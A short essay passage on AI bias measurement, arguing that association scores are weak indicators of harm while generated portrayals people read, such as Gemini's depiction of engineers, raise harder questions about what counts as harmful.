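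How well a bias score indicates harm depends largely on whether people encounter the portrayal it measures. People don't read word vectors, and association scores predict behaviour poorly outside closely matched tests, so researchers should treat those scores as reasons to investigate. But people may read and use a generated story or customer profile, so the portrayal itself can be harmful.

It is still unclear which portrayals are harmful. Gemini's portrayal of engineers as mostly female is inaccurate for the US workforce, but a teacher might welcome it as encouragement for girls. van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce rather than an ideal, and warn that overrepresentation can also mislead. Anyone who calls a portrayal harmful in itself needs to explain what a better one would look like.
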